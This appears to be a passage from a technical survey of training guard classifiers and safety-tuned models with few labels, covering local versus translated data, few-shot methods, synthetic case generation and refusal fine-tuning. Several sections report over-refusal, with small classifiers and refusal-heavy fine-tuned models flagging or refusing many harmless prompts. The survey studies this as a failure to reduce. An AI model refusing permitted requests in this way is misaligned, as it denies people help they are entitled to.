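The best evidence for local data comes from Singapore, where people often speak Singlish, mixing English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in the same sentence. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses to screen text going into and out of its AI services. It is a small network on top of OpenAI's text embeddings, and retraining it takes less than two minutes.

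The researchers trained the same classifier on different data and compared the average F1:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Comments from Singaporean forums only | 80.3% |
| Public English datasets only | 45.3% |
| Both | 81.5% |

The larger amount of local data may explain part of the gap. The final training set had 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 were local comments and 3,776 came from public datasets. The other 2,098 were local comments that a language model had rewritten as questions to a chatbot. Most of the tests were also Singaporean, which is appropriate for a Singaporean service. Foreign definitions of harm are unlikely to explain the gap, because Gemini 2.0 Flash had relabelled the public texts for the project.

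A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Llama Guard 3, the predecessor of Llama Guard 4, scored an F1 of 55% on RabakBench, a test that includes Singlish. After fine-tuning on Singlish data, it scored 90%, slightly higher than the small classifier. The local data helped two very different models.

Adding some public datasets lowered F1 by as much as 30%, and the team dropped three of them, including Aegis 2.0, a collection of more than 33,000 exchanges between people and language models. A mix of 85% local and 15% English texts worked best. In preliminary experiments, Tasawong and colleagues also found that adding general safety data made their guard model worse on cultural cases.

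These experiments support the view that a new setting needs local data, but they don't show how much. The 80.3% figure is for the whole collection of comments, and a tenth of the comments might have done nearly as well.

### Choosing a labeller instead of labelling

Tan and colleagues used three language models, rather than people, to label all 26,207 training texts. They chose the three from six candidates by comparing each model's labels with those of six people, using the Alt-Test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the people best.

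Using a few clinician-labelled messages to choose a labelling model is a good way to stretch a small budget. Suppose one model matches the helpline's clinicians on 85% of messages and another on 75%, and exactly one of them is right on 26%. With 50 labelled messages, the better model would score higher about 90% of the time. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would require around 200, but the helpline only needs to pick a model, which could then label tens of thousands of messages.

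The three models could still share errors. The researchers also discarded any text on which the models did not all agree, because this worked better than using the majority label. That removes many careless errors, but it probably removes many borderline cases too, and their loss would hardly affect F1 on a test with settled labels. A helpline that copies this method should send its clinicians some of the discarded messages, along with a few on which the models agreed.

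### Local data does not travel far

LionGuard 2 does much worse outside Singapore. Tasawong and colleagues tested it on the culturally sensitive prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, using the same measure as in their earlier tests. On one set of these prompts in English, it scored 46.7, while the largest SEA-Guard model scored 59.7. In the region's own languages, the scores were 41.9 and 61.7. LionGuard 2 was not designed for Thai or Burmese, but that can't explain the gap in English. Even neighbouring countries apparently need their own examples, or at least their own rules.

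SEA-Guard's developers took the case for large local datasets furthest, with 870,000 synthetic samples in each of eight languages. Writing that many by hand would be impossible, so language models did most of the work:

1. A model drew up guidelines for a combination of country, cultural topic, type of prompt and intended label.
2. A second model wrote prompts from the guidelines in the voice of a particular local person. This matters because countries share customs but not their details. During the Songkran festival, for example, people bathe statues of the Buddha at the beginning in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand.
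3. Four models wrote responses.
4. A model judged each sample ten times, and the spread of its verdicts determined whether the label was "safe", "sensitive" or "harmful".
5. Software removed samples that did not match the guidelines, as well as those that a simple word-counting classifier could already predict with confidence.

SEA-Guard scored only slightly higher than the best general guard models. Its largest version averaged 80.0 on cultural prompts, compared with 78.0 for the best general model on prompts, which is more than twice its size. On responses it averaged 74.3, compared with 72.8 for the best general model on responses. Performance did not rise steadily as the researchers increased the training set from 200,000 to 600,000 samples per language, though it improved at a million. Cutting the million samples to 870,000 barely lowered performance. The average score was already competitive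 with 200,000 samples, and the researchers chose the larger set mainly to cover rare cases.

Even a million synthetic samples may leave out a taboo that the models writing them have never encountered.

### Taking the cultural data away

Fatehkia and colleagues measured what cultural data adds to FanarGuard by training the same models without it. They scored each version by its average distance from the human ratings and by the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect. Removing the cultural data raised the smallest version's average distance from 0.97 to 1.39 points on the five-point scale and lowered its correlation from 0.39 to 0.13. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the distance rose from 0.81 to 1.08 and the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.15.

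The comparison is somewhat unfair because the versions without cultural data had learned to score safety, while the human ratings measured cultural fit. An answer that calls frog meat a delicacy is safe by most standards but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies, so an accurate safety score should differ from its cultural rating. The experiment shows that safety and cultural fit differ, but it is weaker evidence of how many cultural examples a model needs to learn cultural fit.

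Another result in the same paper favours written policies. The four judge models were given a scoring guide for cultural fit but no training examples. The best of them, Qwen2.5-72B, differed from the human ratings by 0.80 points on average, with a correlation of 0.52. The best version of FanarGuard, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples that these judges had scored, reached 0.79 and 0.54. So a large model with a page of instructions did almost as well as a small model trained on the whole dataset. The dataset's main benefit was a guard model that needs much less compute to run. The other three judges did worse with the same guide, so the written policy's accuracy depended on the model applying it.

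Adding cultural data to IndicGuard's general training data barely changed its overall F1, which went from 0.8204 to 0.8212 for prompts and from 0.7849 to 0.7840 for responses. Both scores fell slightly in each of the 11 languages taken separately. These results don't support Bramhecha and colleagues' report that cultural data improved IndicGuard. Their table that appears to show gains compares one model's results on test sets of different difficulty, not models with different training data. Most of the test cases were probably general ones, so a gain on cultural cases could have gone unnoticed.

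IndicGuard's data may be the cause. Its cultural examples come from *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), which produced 386,661 training samples in nine languages without human labellers. The samples were based on Aegis 2.0, the English dataset that had made the Singapore classifier worse. A language model picked out examples tied to a particular culture and rewrote them for another, changing details such as names, food and festivals. Google Translate then translated the results. Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate again to translate the Hindi version into the other Indian languages. A cultural example in Tamil may therefore have started as an English prompt about another country and been translated into Hindi and then Tamil without a Tamil speaker ever checking it.

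The CultureGuard method has a deeper limitation. After rewriting an example for a new culture, Joshi and colleagues kept it only if a majority of four models gave it the same label as the original. This filter removes rewrites that accidentally became harmless, but it also removes examples whose correct label changes between cultures. It would remove the frog meat answer, even though examples like that show where a local boundary differs.

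Their own results fit this explanation. Averaged over eight tests, the English-only guard model had an F1 of 64.2%. Training on plain translations raised this to 81.7%, and cultural adaptation added another 1.1 points. Translation therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, at least on tests that mostly measure general harms.

### Translating the message or the training data

Tan and colleagues had the opposite experience with translation. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate their Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, then measured F1 on three Tamil tests:

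| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and public English (final version) | 66.5% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Singlish only | 50.9% | 45.6% | 30.0% |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1% | 36.5% | 23.1% |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2% | 21.3% | 9.2% |

Adding translated Tamil data made the classifier worse at Tamil. Adding the public English data improved its Tamil results a great deal, though it had barely changed the overall average. The final version was still weaker in Tamil than several general guard models, so Tamil speakers benefited least from the Singlish data.

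After reading some of the translations, the researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini had toned down insults or misunderstood their context. Each softened text would have kept its original label, so the classifier would have learned to flag harmless Tamil sentences as violations. This is another shared error that more translations of the same kind would reinforce.

Joshi et al. and Fatehkia et al. both used Google Translate, partly because language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. Three annotators gave a sample of FanarGuard's translations an average of 4.49 out of 5, although one translation had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". The source texts were also in ordinary English, which is easier to translate than Singlish slang. But many of the tests on which these guard models did well were also translations, and may not resemble what people in those countries write.

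Translated training data does not always fail, and filtering it can also help. In a Hindi study covered by Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones for aligning an assistant.

The alternative is to leave the classifier in English and translate each incoming message. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that this gave better results in 13 of 16 languages than classifiers that had not been trained on data like the test data. Translation helped more when the language was high-resource and the translation system was good. After translation, conventional classifiers also did better than language models acting as judges, including in six of seven comparisons in low-resource languages.

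Lemofouet and colleagues overstate this result when they say translation "always" performs better for most low-resource languages. Translation performed worse in three languages, and its advantage was smaller where resources were scarcer. The comparison is evidence about what to do before good local labels exist, and it doesn't show that translation beats a classifier trained on them.

Translating inputs may be safer than translating training data because translation into English is usually better than translation out of it, and the English only has to preserve enough meaning for a verdict. A badly translated input also affects only its own verdict, while a mistake repeated throughout the training data can move the boundary for every later message. None of these studies compared the two approaches using the same translator, classifier and messages, so the size of the difference is unknown.

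Neither approach supplies local facts that the model lacks. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which a language model answering in Hausa, a West African language, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Even a perfect English translation of the products' names would not have revealed that they were toxic. The helpline could translate incoming messages from the first day, but a local clinician would still have to point out that the remedy is dangerous.

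## Building a classifier from tens or hundreds of labels

Once the clinicians have labelled a few hundred messages, the helpline still needs software to classify new ones. The simplest option is to put some of the labelled messages in a language model's prompt. The helpline could also train a small classifier on top of an unchanged model, or adjust a small part of the model. If it has a clear policy but few labels, a language model can write a thousand cases to train a smaller model.

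### How much each method adjusts

In-context examples, which are labelled cases in a prompt, don't change the model's weights. A classifier on frozen embeddings has one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, that is 4,097 parameters.

Prompt tuning puts a few artificial words in front of every message, and training adjusts only the numbers that represent these words. Ten such words are represented by 81,920 numbers in the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model that Mozes and colleagues adapted.

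Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each of the model's weight matrices W, and replaces W with W + BA, apart from a scaling factor. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix W has about a million weights, while B and A of rank 16 have 32,768 in total.

The more numbers training can adjust, the more ways there are to fit the same labels, and most of those ways give wrong verdicts on new messages. Adjusting 81,920 numbers instead of all of PaLM's parameters lowers the bound on how many random labels are needed for 5% error from 14 trillion to about 18 million. Pretraining has to account for the remaining reduction, from 18 million labels to 80.

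### Examples in the prompt

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested in-context examples for detecting illicit online promotion, averaging results over 10 random draws. For yes-or-no verdicts, most of the improvement came from the first 16 to 32 examples. Sorting messages into several categories took more examples. Two small models, Phi-3-small and Phi-3-mini, gave noticeably different results depending on which examples they were given.

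Adding examples can also make a model worse. In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built an image guard model in two sizes and gave it 0 to 10 examples of how to handle new categories. The 8-billion-parameter version did best with four examples and got worse with more, perhaps because it focused too much on the examples. The 2-billion-parameter version did poorly throughout because it kept applying its training categories. The number of examples made little difference to GPT-4o's performance.

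Because harmful images are hard to obtain, the examples in that experiment were text written from the category definitions, and nobody had to label an image to make them. The peak at four therefore indicates how much extra text this model could use, but it is little evidence of how many expert judgements a new setting needs.

A fixed set of examples may not be enough on its own. On a moderation test with five categories, *Case as Judge* (2026) reports average recall of 52% with no examples, 68% with a fixed set and 82% after fine-tuning. A system that looked up similar past cases and decided by a vote among them reached 90%, but it needs an archive of past cases.

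In-context examples are most useful for quick changes. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), users could block a new category of content or unblock an old one by supplying a few examples. This method was competitive with fine-tuned models on benchmarks, but tests on real posts from the social network Mastodon revealed weaknesses that did not show up on the benchmarks. Adding reasons to the prompts helped reduce false alarms.

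### A small classifier on a frozen model

Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, gave Llama 2 7B a text followed by a question, such as whether a tweet was ironic. They then trained a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers from the model's last layer instead of using the model's answer. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. LionGuard 2, the Singapore classifier, also uses frozen embeddings.

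With 4,097 weights, such a classifier could usually fit any set of verdicts on 120 messages, even random ones. Buckmann and Hill therefore added a penalty, equal to a constant times the sum of the squared weights, to the quantity that training minimises. Large weights increase the penalty, so training favours features shared by many labelled messages over details that identify a single message.

On most of their 17 tasks, a small classifier beat GPT-4, which saw no examples, with 60 to 75 labels per class. It needed 62 per class to beat GPT-4 at detecting hateful tweets and 125 at detecting offensive ones. GPT-4 was a weak baseline on these two tasks, with accuracies of 0.69 and 0.70, and the small classifier reached only 0.72 on each with 400 labels in total.

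An organisation that only prompts a large model still needs labelled cases to check whether it works, so training a small classifier may not require extra labels. Buckmann and Hill found that by the time they had enough labels to say with confidence which system was better, they also had enough to train the small classifier well.

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes a classifier that needs no training. It stores a language model's internal activations for 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. It classifies a new message by a vote among the 13 most similar stored prompts, with closer ones counting for more. It repeats this at nine layers of the model and gives more weight to layers that separate the two classes well. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) had already found that different layers suit different tasks. The system also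 takes a second vote using a separate embedding model, then uses the more confident result or blends the two if their confidence is similar.

Abdelfattah and colleagues report that kNNGuard matched or beat fine-tuned guard models in six domains, and that moving it to a new domain requires only a new bank of prompts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested it on a general safety dataset with two 4-billion-parameter models. On short prompts, the AUROC was 0.81 with one model and 0.75 with the other. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable message, so guessing would give 0.5.

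On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the scores of the part that uses the language model's activations fell to 0.59 and 0.52, because all the stored prompts were short. Adding a second bank of 100 long labelled prompts raised its average score from 0.55 to 0.72. A helpline could have the same problem if its bank held only one-line texts and some women sent long voice messages, so it would need labels for both.

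### False alarms from small classifiers

Small classifiers are prone to over-refusal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that such classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not transfer to another, so anyone who reuses such a classifier needs labels from the new context to reset the threshold.

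More labels do not necessarily fix this. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on 29,000 labelled prompts. These models beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on test prompts from the same dataset, but they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%. If the helpline's labels are mostly emergencies and small talk, its classifier may learn to flag any mention of blood.

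### Where the 80-example figure comes from

The claim that 80 examples can be enough comes from Mozes and colleagues in 2023. They tuned prompts for PaLM and for T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on training sets of 10 to 2,000 labelled examples. They ran each experiment with three random draws and averaged the results. The table shows F1 on three tests of offensive chat messages. People wrote the adversarial messages to get past an existing classifier.

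| | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 24,000 labels | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PaLM, 6 or 12 examples in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, tuned on 80 labels | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PaLM, tuned on 2,000 labels | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| T5 XXL, tuned on 80 labels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| T5 XXL, tuned on 2,000 labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

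PaLM tuned on the 80 labels clearly beat BERT on adversarial messages and beat it by a smaller margin on whole conversations. On ordinary messages the two scored about the same, and PaLM did slightly better with a few examples in its prompt and no tuning. Scores kept rising up to 2,000 labels, so 80 were enough to beat an older system but not to reach PaLM's best performance.

With 80 labels, T5 XXL was useless because it classified nearly everything as safe, even though it had only 40,960 adjustable parameters, half as many as PaLM. Having fewer parameters to adjust helps only if the underlying model already has the right concepts, and even a current model could lack the concepts needed for a local taboo.

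### The labels that 80 leaves out

Mozes and colleagues made violations half of each training set, so 80 labels included 40 violations. About 1% of the helpline's messages are emergencies, so a clinician would have to screen about 4,000 randomly chosen messages to find 40. If each message takes 30 seconds, the screening would take 33 hours.

The dialogue experiments used another 500 labelled cases to choose which version of the tuned prompt to keep, bringing the total to 580 before any testing. The helpline can avoid needing these extra labels by fixing the training settings in advance, as Buckmann and Hill mostly did, but the resulting classifier may be somewhat worse.

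If the clinicians label only messages that the helpline's guard model has flagged, about 80 labels are enough, but the training set contains none of the emergencies the guard model misses.

A balanced training set also distorts the classifier's scores. Suppose half of a nurse helpline's training cases are emergencies, but only 1% of its real messages are. The helpline then has to divide the odds implied by each score by 99. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced set but 9 to 99 in real traffic, or about an 8% chance of an emergency. If the helpline treated 0.9 as near certainty, its nurses would get about eleven false alarms for every emergency at that score.

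### Borrowing labels from older rules

Sometimes an organisation has many labels for its old rules and only a handful for a new one. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, followed up the work on PaLM by studying this situation. They started with a version of PaLM fine-tuned on four rules and took five random examples of a fifth. They then used software to find the 100 older labelled examples most similar to those five, and prompt-tuned the model on all 105.

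One task was to judge how acceptable people's actions were on a five-point scale. For the rule on fairness and cheating, F1 was 24.5 out of 100 with no new examples and 25.3 with five. Adding 100 similar borrowed cases raised it to 37.3, while adding 100 random ones left it at 25.3. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, the five examples helped by themselves. For threats, they raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76, and adding the similar borrowed cases raised it to about 0.9.

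The same experiments directly support training fewer parameters. Training all 62 billion on the 105 cases for the fairness rule gave an F1 of 34.5, compared with 37.3 when fewer were trained. For the degradation rule, the scores were 28.5 and 38.2. The choice matters less with plenty of labels. With their 29,000 labels, Alderete and colleagues found LoRA and full fine-tuning equivalent for one type of model, once they had chosen both learning rates by the same search.

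They also trained the LoRA version to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, which raised accuracy by 4 points. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not raise accuracy. The helpline can therefore also use the reasons its clinicians write down to train its classifier.

If the helpline already runs a service in another country, borrowing labelled cases from there could save it many labels, since most emergencies are the same everywhere. But the borrowed cases keep the labels they were given in that country. The borrowed messages most similar to a question about the dangerous local remedy may be questions about harmless herbal teas, all labelled acceptable. Five local examples would then be outnumbered by 100 foreign ones that support the wrong rule. A clinician should read the borrowed cases before the helpline trains on them.

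### Growing a thousand cases from ten

Synthetic expansion replaces most of the labelling with writing by machine. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, produced training sets with no human labels:

1. The system receives a rule in plain language and 10 to 30 unlabelled sample inputs. A language model, GPT-5-mini, lists the dimensions along which cases can vary in ways that affect the verdict, then lists possible values for each. For a rule about users who repeat themselves, one value is a message in which a word has been swapped for its opposite.
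2. Software picks a dimension, a value and a verdict at random. The model writes a borderline case to match, with an argument for the verdict.
3. Three copies of the model debate the case. An advocate always defends the intended verdict. Two judges, one lenient and one strict, decide for themselves and may change their minds after reading the arguments. The case enters the training set if both judges agree with the intended verdict within two rounds.
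4. If they don't, the model rewrites the case to meet their objections and the debate starts again. The system drops cases that keep failing.
5. Once there are 1,000 cases, a smaller model is fine-tuned on them.

One rule prohibited a chatbot from disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. When asked for an acceptable case, the model wrote one in which the chatbot listed the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges objected, and in the revised version the chatbot gave the locations of service centres instead. Without the debate, the case would have taught the guard model to allow a clear violation.

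Such errors were common enough to affect accuracy, which in one comparison was 0.85 on human-curated test cases with the debate and 0.58 without any check. When a single model criticised and revised its own cases, accuracy was 0.53, probably because the model tended to repeat its first mistake.

The table shows accuracy on the human-curated tests, which cover a rule on repeated messages, the GPS rule, a set of instructions for an AI agent's plans, and a rule for recognising health advice.

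| | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

GPT-4.1-nano performed at about chance on two of the four tasks before fine-tuning, and was the best or joint best model on all four afterwards. It beat GPT-5-mini, which had written its training data, by about three cases out of 158 on repetition and about two out of 164 on plans, and tied with it on privacy. Its lead over GPT-5-mini was large only on health advice, where GPT-4.1 came within eight cases out of 200 of the fine-tuned model. These results are good evidence that a small, cheap model can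 learn to apply a written rule as a larger model does, but much weaker evidence that it becomes a better judge than the larger model.

Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a guardrail vendor, so they had a commercial interest in the result, although they have published their code and data. The prompted models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The method still required human work, since the tests contained 634 human-curated cases and another 478 synthetic ones that a person had verified.

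### What synthetic cases can't supply

Synthetic cases can only teach a classifier verdicts that follow from the policy or from what the generating model has already learned. For example, if the policy classes reduced fetal movement after the first trimester as an emergency, a model can write hundreds of useful variations with different weeks and wordings. But if a local remedy is dangerous and neither the policy nor the model contains that fact, a thousand synthetic cases about herbal remedies will all teach the classifier to allow that remedy.

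Generated cases can also reflect norms the model learned in training instead of the organisation's policy. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that this happens when a model is asked for "unsafe" examples. Checking that cases look real doesn't solve this. In *Fence* (2026), one model writes cases from a guardrail definition and a few safe samples, while another tries to tell them from real ones. The second model doesn't check whether a case breaks the rule, so a realistic message with the wrong label could get through.

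The debate in BARRED checks verdicts, but it also removes cases that the rule doesn't settle. One generated text listed the symptoms of different kinds of conjunctivitis. One judge considered this health advice because it could influence a reader's decisions, and the other disagreed. They still disagreed after two rounds, so the model rewrote the text without the symptoms. This made the text easier to classify but left undecided whether a list of symptoms counts as advice.

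Disputed cases are therefore worth keeping because, like disagreements over real messages, they raise questions for the clinicians. In more than 30% of 1,350 debates about plans, the judges disagreed at some point or both rejected the intended verdict, though some of those cases simply contained mistakes.

The clinicians should also read some of the cases where the judges agreed. Both judges might assume, for instance, that light bleeding is safe if the woman saw a doctor yesterday, and the classifier would then learn that as a rule.

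The methods can be combined. The helpline could fine-tune a small model on synthetic cases for the rules its policy states clearly, and add its clinicians' labels for the exceptions. The table gives rough numbers from these experiments, excluding the labels needed for a final test.

| Method | Labels for training | Hidden costs | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | About 4 to 32 | Longer prompts, and extra labels to compare different sets of examples | The first weeks in a new setting, or a rule with a few exceptions |
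| Small classifier on a frozen model | About 100 to 250, half of them violations | Screening for violations, a new threshold for each setting, and false alarms on look-alikes | Heavy traffic and rules that change often |
| Prompt tuning | 80 to 2,000, half of them violations | Screening, up to 500 more labels to choose a version, and access to the model's internals | A large model that already has the right concepts |
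| Prompt tuning with borrowed labels | 5 new and 100 old | An archive of labels for similar rules, and a check that the old verdicts still apply | A new rule that resembles existing ones |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic cases | None, but 10 to 30 sample inputs | A complete policy, thousands of model calls, and expert review of disputed cases | A clear policy that a small, cheap guard model has to apply |

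## Training the model itself when to refuse

A classifier can pick out the messages that need a nurse, but the chatbot still replies to the women who sent them. The helpline could use one fixed reply for all of these messages, or it could turn the clinicians' verdicts into examples of good answers and train the chatbot on them to recognise such messages and answer them well.

### What an example teaches an assistant

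In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a message and the answer the assistant should give. Training makes that answer more probable one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the message, yₜ is token number t of the answer, and p is the probability the model gives that token after reading the message and the answer so far.

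An answer of 100 tokens adds 100 terms to this sum, and most of them have little to do with whether to refuse. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured where in the answer that decision happens by comparing the predictions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with those of a copy instructed to refuse. On 500 harmful prompts, the predictions differed most over the first 10 tokens, where the model might begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", and much less after the first 30.

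The remaining tokens still change the model. When Fu and colleagues trained the same small model on safe answers from a much larger one, its average score on reasoning and coding tests fell from 51.7 to 39.1. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family showed no drop. Training a separate guard model does not risk weakening the main model in this way.

### A thousand examples, then a few hundred

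The idea that a small set of examples can be enough goes back to *LIMA* (2023). Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a strong general assistant. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly brings out the style of response users want. If they are right, the number of examples needed to teach a norm depends on whether the model already learned that norm in pretraining.

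Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, most of them refusals, to a training set of 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers. Without the additions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it a great deal without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks. Two other models behaved similarly.

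With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The questions came from an early version of XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

The form of the examples also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote questions such as "How do I break into a house?" as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten ones. A helpline chatbot trained only on neatly typed questions could similarly fail to refuse harmful requests in rambling voice messages.

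### When more refusals do harm

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 2 and examples from the same safety dataset. They compared random examples with a selection that contained only refusals of harmful instructions, spread evenly over different types of harm. The table shows how often attacks on the model succeeded. With no safety examples, about 58% succeeded.

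| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals spread over types of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With 150 examples, selecting them helped about as much as adding 50 random ones. With 1,000, selection changed the result by less than one percentage point. Over-refusal rose noticeably with the number of examples, as Bianchi and colleagues had found.

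Bad examples may explain some of the over-refusal. One instruction in the dataset is to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies, and the answer given begins "No, robbery is illegal in Kentucky". Training on that example teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. But over-refusal also rose when Pham and colleagues used only examples that a classifier had identified as refusals of harmful instructions, so removing the bad examples would probably not have been enough. If every training example that mentions robbery is a refusal, a model can fit them all by refusing anything about robbery.

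### Refusals and answers in equal numbers

One remedy is to include harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. These would serve as the acceptable case in a contrast pair. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset on this principle and named it Less is Safer. Half of its 2,400 examples are harmful prompts with safe answers, and half are harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

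To choose the harmful half, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into many features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as biological weapons or punctuation. A feature counted as safety-related if harmful prompts activated it more often than ordinary instructions did. This test is loose, and features for subjects such as health statistics also passed it. Software then picked 1,200 prompts from a set of about 19,000, each time taking the prompt with the highest value of

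safety features not yet covered / number of words

Long prompts activate more features simply because they are long, so without the division they would have filled the dataset. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a 212-word prompt that made the same request about violent protests three times ranked 18,773rd.

For the harmless half, a language model rewrote 1,200 easy prompts to make them look more dangerous. A prompt entered the dataset only if a guard model flagged it and another language model judged it harmless. Otherwise, the first model tried again. One qualifying prompt asks for the easiest way to get sued for defamation after posting something online. A language model then wrote answers that helped with the harmless part of each request and handled the risky part with care. A professional content reviewer checked 200 of the prompts and found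 91% suitable.

Li and colleagues compared the result with three larger datasets, and with random samples of 2,400 from each. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base and a version of LLaMA 3.1 that could follow instructions but had no safety training. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got unsafe answers, averaged over six sets of prompts, and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, averaged over five.

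| Training data | LLaMA: unsafe | LLaMA: refused | LLaMA: F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: refused | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 28% | 0.82 | 9.7% | 16% | 0.87 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52% | 0.64 | 5.1% | 35% | 0.77 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49% | 0.67 | 2.8% | 40% | 0.74 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1% | 48% | 0.68 | 4.2% | 35% | 0.77 |
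| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 51% | 0.65 | 3.9% | 37% | 0.76 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 37% | 0.71 | 10.2% | 33% | 0.77 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 29% | 0.79 | 10.1% | 28% | 0.80 |

F1 here combines the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely with the share of harmless ones it answered. Unlike a guard model's F1, it doesn't depend on the proportion of prompts that are harmful.

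Less is Safer has the best F1 on both models because it best balances unsafe answers against needless refusals. Training on either TRIDENT dataset left fewer unsafe answers but led to far more refusals. On Qwen, switching from Less is Safer to the full TRIDENT-Edge dataset would avoid about 7 unsafe answers per 100 harmful prompts and add about 24 refusals per 100 harmless ones. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, TRIDENT-Edge would be the better choice only if an unsafe answer were more than 3.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. On LLaMA, the threshold is about 9 times. For a helpline, missing an emergency is probably more than 9 times as bad as a needless refusal, but harmless messages are also far more common than emergencies, which favours Less is Safer.

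### Where the advantage comes from

The lead over TRIDENT seems to come mostly from the harmless prompts. When Li and colleagues trained LLaMA only on 2,400 harmful prompts that they had selected for coverage, it gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of harmful prompts and refused 56% of harmless ones. Training on a random sample of TRIDENT-Edge gave nearly the same results. Training on harmless prompts alone raised unsafe answers to 27% and lowered refusals of harmless prompts to 18%.

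Selecting for coverage did help against disguised attacks. In a separate experiment with 1,200 harmful prompts, one set of such attacks succeeded 10% of the time after selection for coverage, 20% after random selection, and 18% when the researchers took typical prompts from each cluster. The difference was small for plainly harmful prompts from the same benchmark, which succeeded 2.2% of the time after selection for coverage and 3.5% after random selection.

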